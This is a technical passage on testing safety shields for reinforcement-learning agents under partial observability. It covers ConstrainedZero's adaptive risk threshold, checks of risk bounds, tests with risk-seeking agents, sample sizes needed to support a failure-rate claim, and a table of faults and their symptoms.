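In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues replace proven bounds with a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from a summary of the belief. They train it on simulated runs, each labelled by whether it ended in failure. The network also estimates future reward and suggests promising actions. A tree search then considers only actions whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold and picks the one with the best combination of estimated reward and exploration value.

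The threshold changes during the search. Let Δ₀ be the permitted failure probability and η a step size. Whenever the estimate for an action is above the current threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀); otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀. With Δ₀ = 0.01, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The program keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions explored so far, which ensures that at least one action passes. It never applies a threshold below Δ₀, so the adaptation can only loosen the limit.

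At the rover's start, with a limit of 0.03 and accurate estimates, the threshold would rise to at least 0.0468 and let the rover scan. This has the same effect as allowing the safest action when the set of allowed actions is empty. But the threshold could temporarily rise further if the search also explored the exits, whose risk is 0.5.

Moss and colleagues tested the method in 100 runs on each of three tasks: aircraft collision avoidance, underground storage of carbon dioxide, and LightDark, a navigation task in which the agent must work out where it is before it stops.

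| Task | Permitted failure rate | With adaptation | With a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Carbon dioxide storage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

A fixed threshold led to more failures than one that can only loosen, which seems odd. Moss and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a fixed threshold does not change with the outcomes of the search. The way their program handles an empty set of allowed actions may also have contributed. It multiplies an action's score by zero if the action fails the test, so when every action fails, all the scores are equal and the choice is arbitrary.

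The results are good, but they come with no guarantee. The estimates are not upper bounds, and the theory behind the moving threshold doesn't make them upper bounds. Also, 100 runs can't confirm a limit of 1%. If none fail, they show only that the risk is probably below 3%, and if one fails, that it is probably below 4.7%. A designer could still use such a network to order the search or suggest a fallback policy, and then base the decision on a proven bound.

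None of these experiments tests a learner in a POMDP behind a shield with a proven bound on a nonzero risk. Scarbro and Mangal's interval-belief shield comes closest, with a probability bound over a fixed number of steps, but it filters an already trained controller. A bounded-risk shield for a learner therefore needs thorough testing.

### Checking the bounds on a small model

The first test needs a model small enough to solve exactly. For every belief and action in it, the lower bound must not exceed the exact risk and the upper bound must not fall below it. The rover and two variants catch the most common errors:

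- In the original chamber, the first scan has a risk of 0.0468. A coarse grid gives 0.0142, which reveals the error if the program treats this number as an upper bound.
- With a broken scanner, the first scan has a risk of 0.505. A program that averages visible-state risks still returns 0.01.
- If the rover can wait safely outside the chamber, its minimal risk is zero. A program that handles loops badly may return 0.0468.

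The designer should then vary the threshold λ and the depth of the tree. Raising λ must never remove an action from the allowed list. With suitable leaf values, a deeper tree can only raise the lower bound and reduce the upper one. If a shallow tree allows an action and a deeper one shows that it is too risky, at least one of the bounds is wrong.

A finite-horizon shield needs a separate check, because the risk that its threshold limits depends on the length of the horizon. In one task of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent first chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, both 100 steps long. The final policy had a 40.1% risk of a violation with horizons of 6 to 75 steps, and zero risk with horizons of 100 steps or more. In a second task, near a gravity well, the risk fell gradually from 47.1% at 6 steps to 1.5% at 200, and the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.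 If the results still change when the designer doubles the horizon, the original horizon was too short.

### Testing with agents that seek risk

A test should report failures, stuck runs and permissiveness separately, because a single score would not show whether a shield prevents failures mainly by stopping runs. Permissiveness also depends on the agent. In the large drone task of Heck and colleagues, a shield that allows only the safest actions left 16% of a greedy agent's actions unchanged, but 98.7% of a cautious agent's. The second figure is high mainly because the cautious agent usually proposed the safest actions anyway.

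The measured risk depends on the agent too. Heck and colleagues tried an additive delta-shield on the same task with a limit of 0.05. The total risk was 0 for the greedy agent and 0.014 for the cautious one, but 0.101 for one that acted at random, so testing only the first two would not have shown that the risk could exceed the limit.

Even a random agent is not the worst case, so the designer should also test an agent that tries to cause a violation. Picking the riskiest allowed action at each step does not always maximize total risk. With λ = 0.05, a rover that does this leaves at a lead of 2 and has a total risk of only 0.0559, far below that of a rover that scans forever. On a small model, the designer can calculate the highest total risk that any sequence of allowed actions can produce, and on a large one, can train a learner to search for such a sequence by rewarding it for each violation.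 This test shows whether the shield limits the risk of the whole run or only the risk of each decision.

A support-based shield is a useful comparison for a bounded-risk shield. When both use the same model and specification, every action the support-based shield allows has zero risk, so the bounded-risk shield should allow it too. If the bounded-risk shield blocks such an action, its upper bound on the risk is too loose. If it allows hardly any other actions, the designer gains little from using the probabilities and may prefer the simpler support-based shield.

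### How many runs support a claimed risk

Suppose the designer claims that the risk of failure per run is below 1%. If the true risk were 1% or more, the chance of n independent runs without a failure would be at most 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The claim therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. Dividing 3 by the claimed risk approximates this number, giving 300 here. A risk limit of 5% needs 59 runs, and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995.

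The designer has to fix the number of runs beforehand and count every failure. The test needs 473 runs if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. These larger tests are less likely to reject a good shield by chance. A shield with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure.

All the runs must use the same shield and the same finished policy, because the result applies only to that combination. If half of 300 runs get stuck and the rest finish without a failure, the 150 finished runs support an upper limit of only about 2% on the failure rate among runs that finish. Simulating runs from the shield's own model can reveal programming errors, but showing that the model is wrong requires a real environment or an independently built simulator.

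### Faults and their symptoms

| Fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The program uses a lower bound as an upper bound | On the small model, the "upper bound" is below the exact risk |
| The belief update uses the proposed action instead of the executed one | The belief predicts observations worse after the shield has replaced an action |
| The belief has lost a possible state | An observation arrives that the belief considers impossible, or the belief stays certain despite contrary evidence |
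| The sensor model is too optimistic | In a simulator, states with a belief of 0.97 are the true state much less than 97% of the time |
| The upper bound is not inductive | The shield blocks every action although its bound at the current belief is at most λ |
| The bounds are too loose | Most blocked actions are unresolved, and deeper calculation allows many of them |
| The horizon is too short | Failures occur more than h steps after an irreversible action |
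| Risk accumulates over the run | Every logged risk is at most λ, but the failure rate is higher and grows with the length of the run |
| The fallback makes most of the decisions | Fallback entries dominate the log |
| The shield prevents failures mainly by stopping | Failures are rare, but many runs get stuck |

Before relying on the test, the designer can introduce each fault deliberately in a small model and check that the symptom appears.
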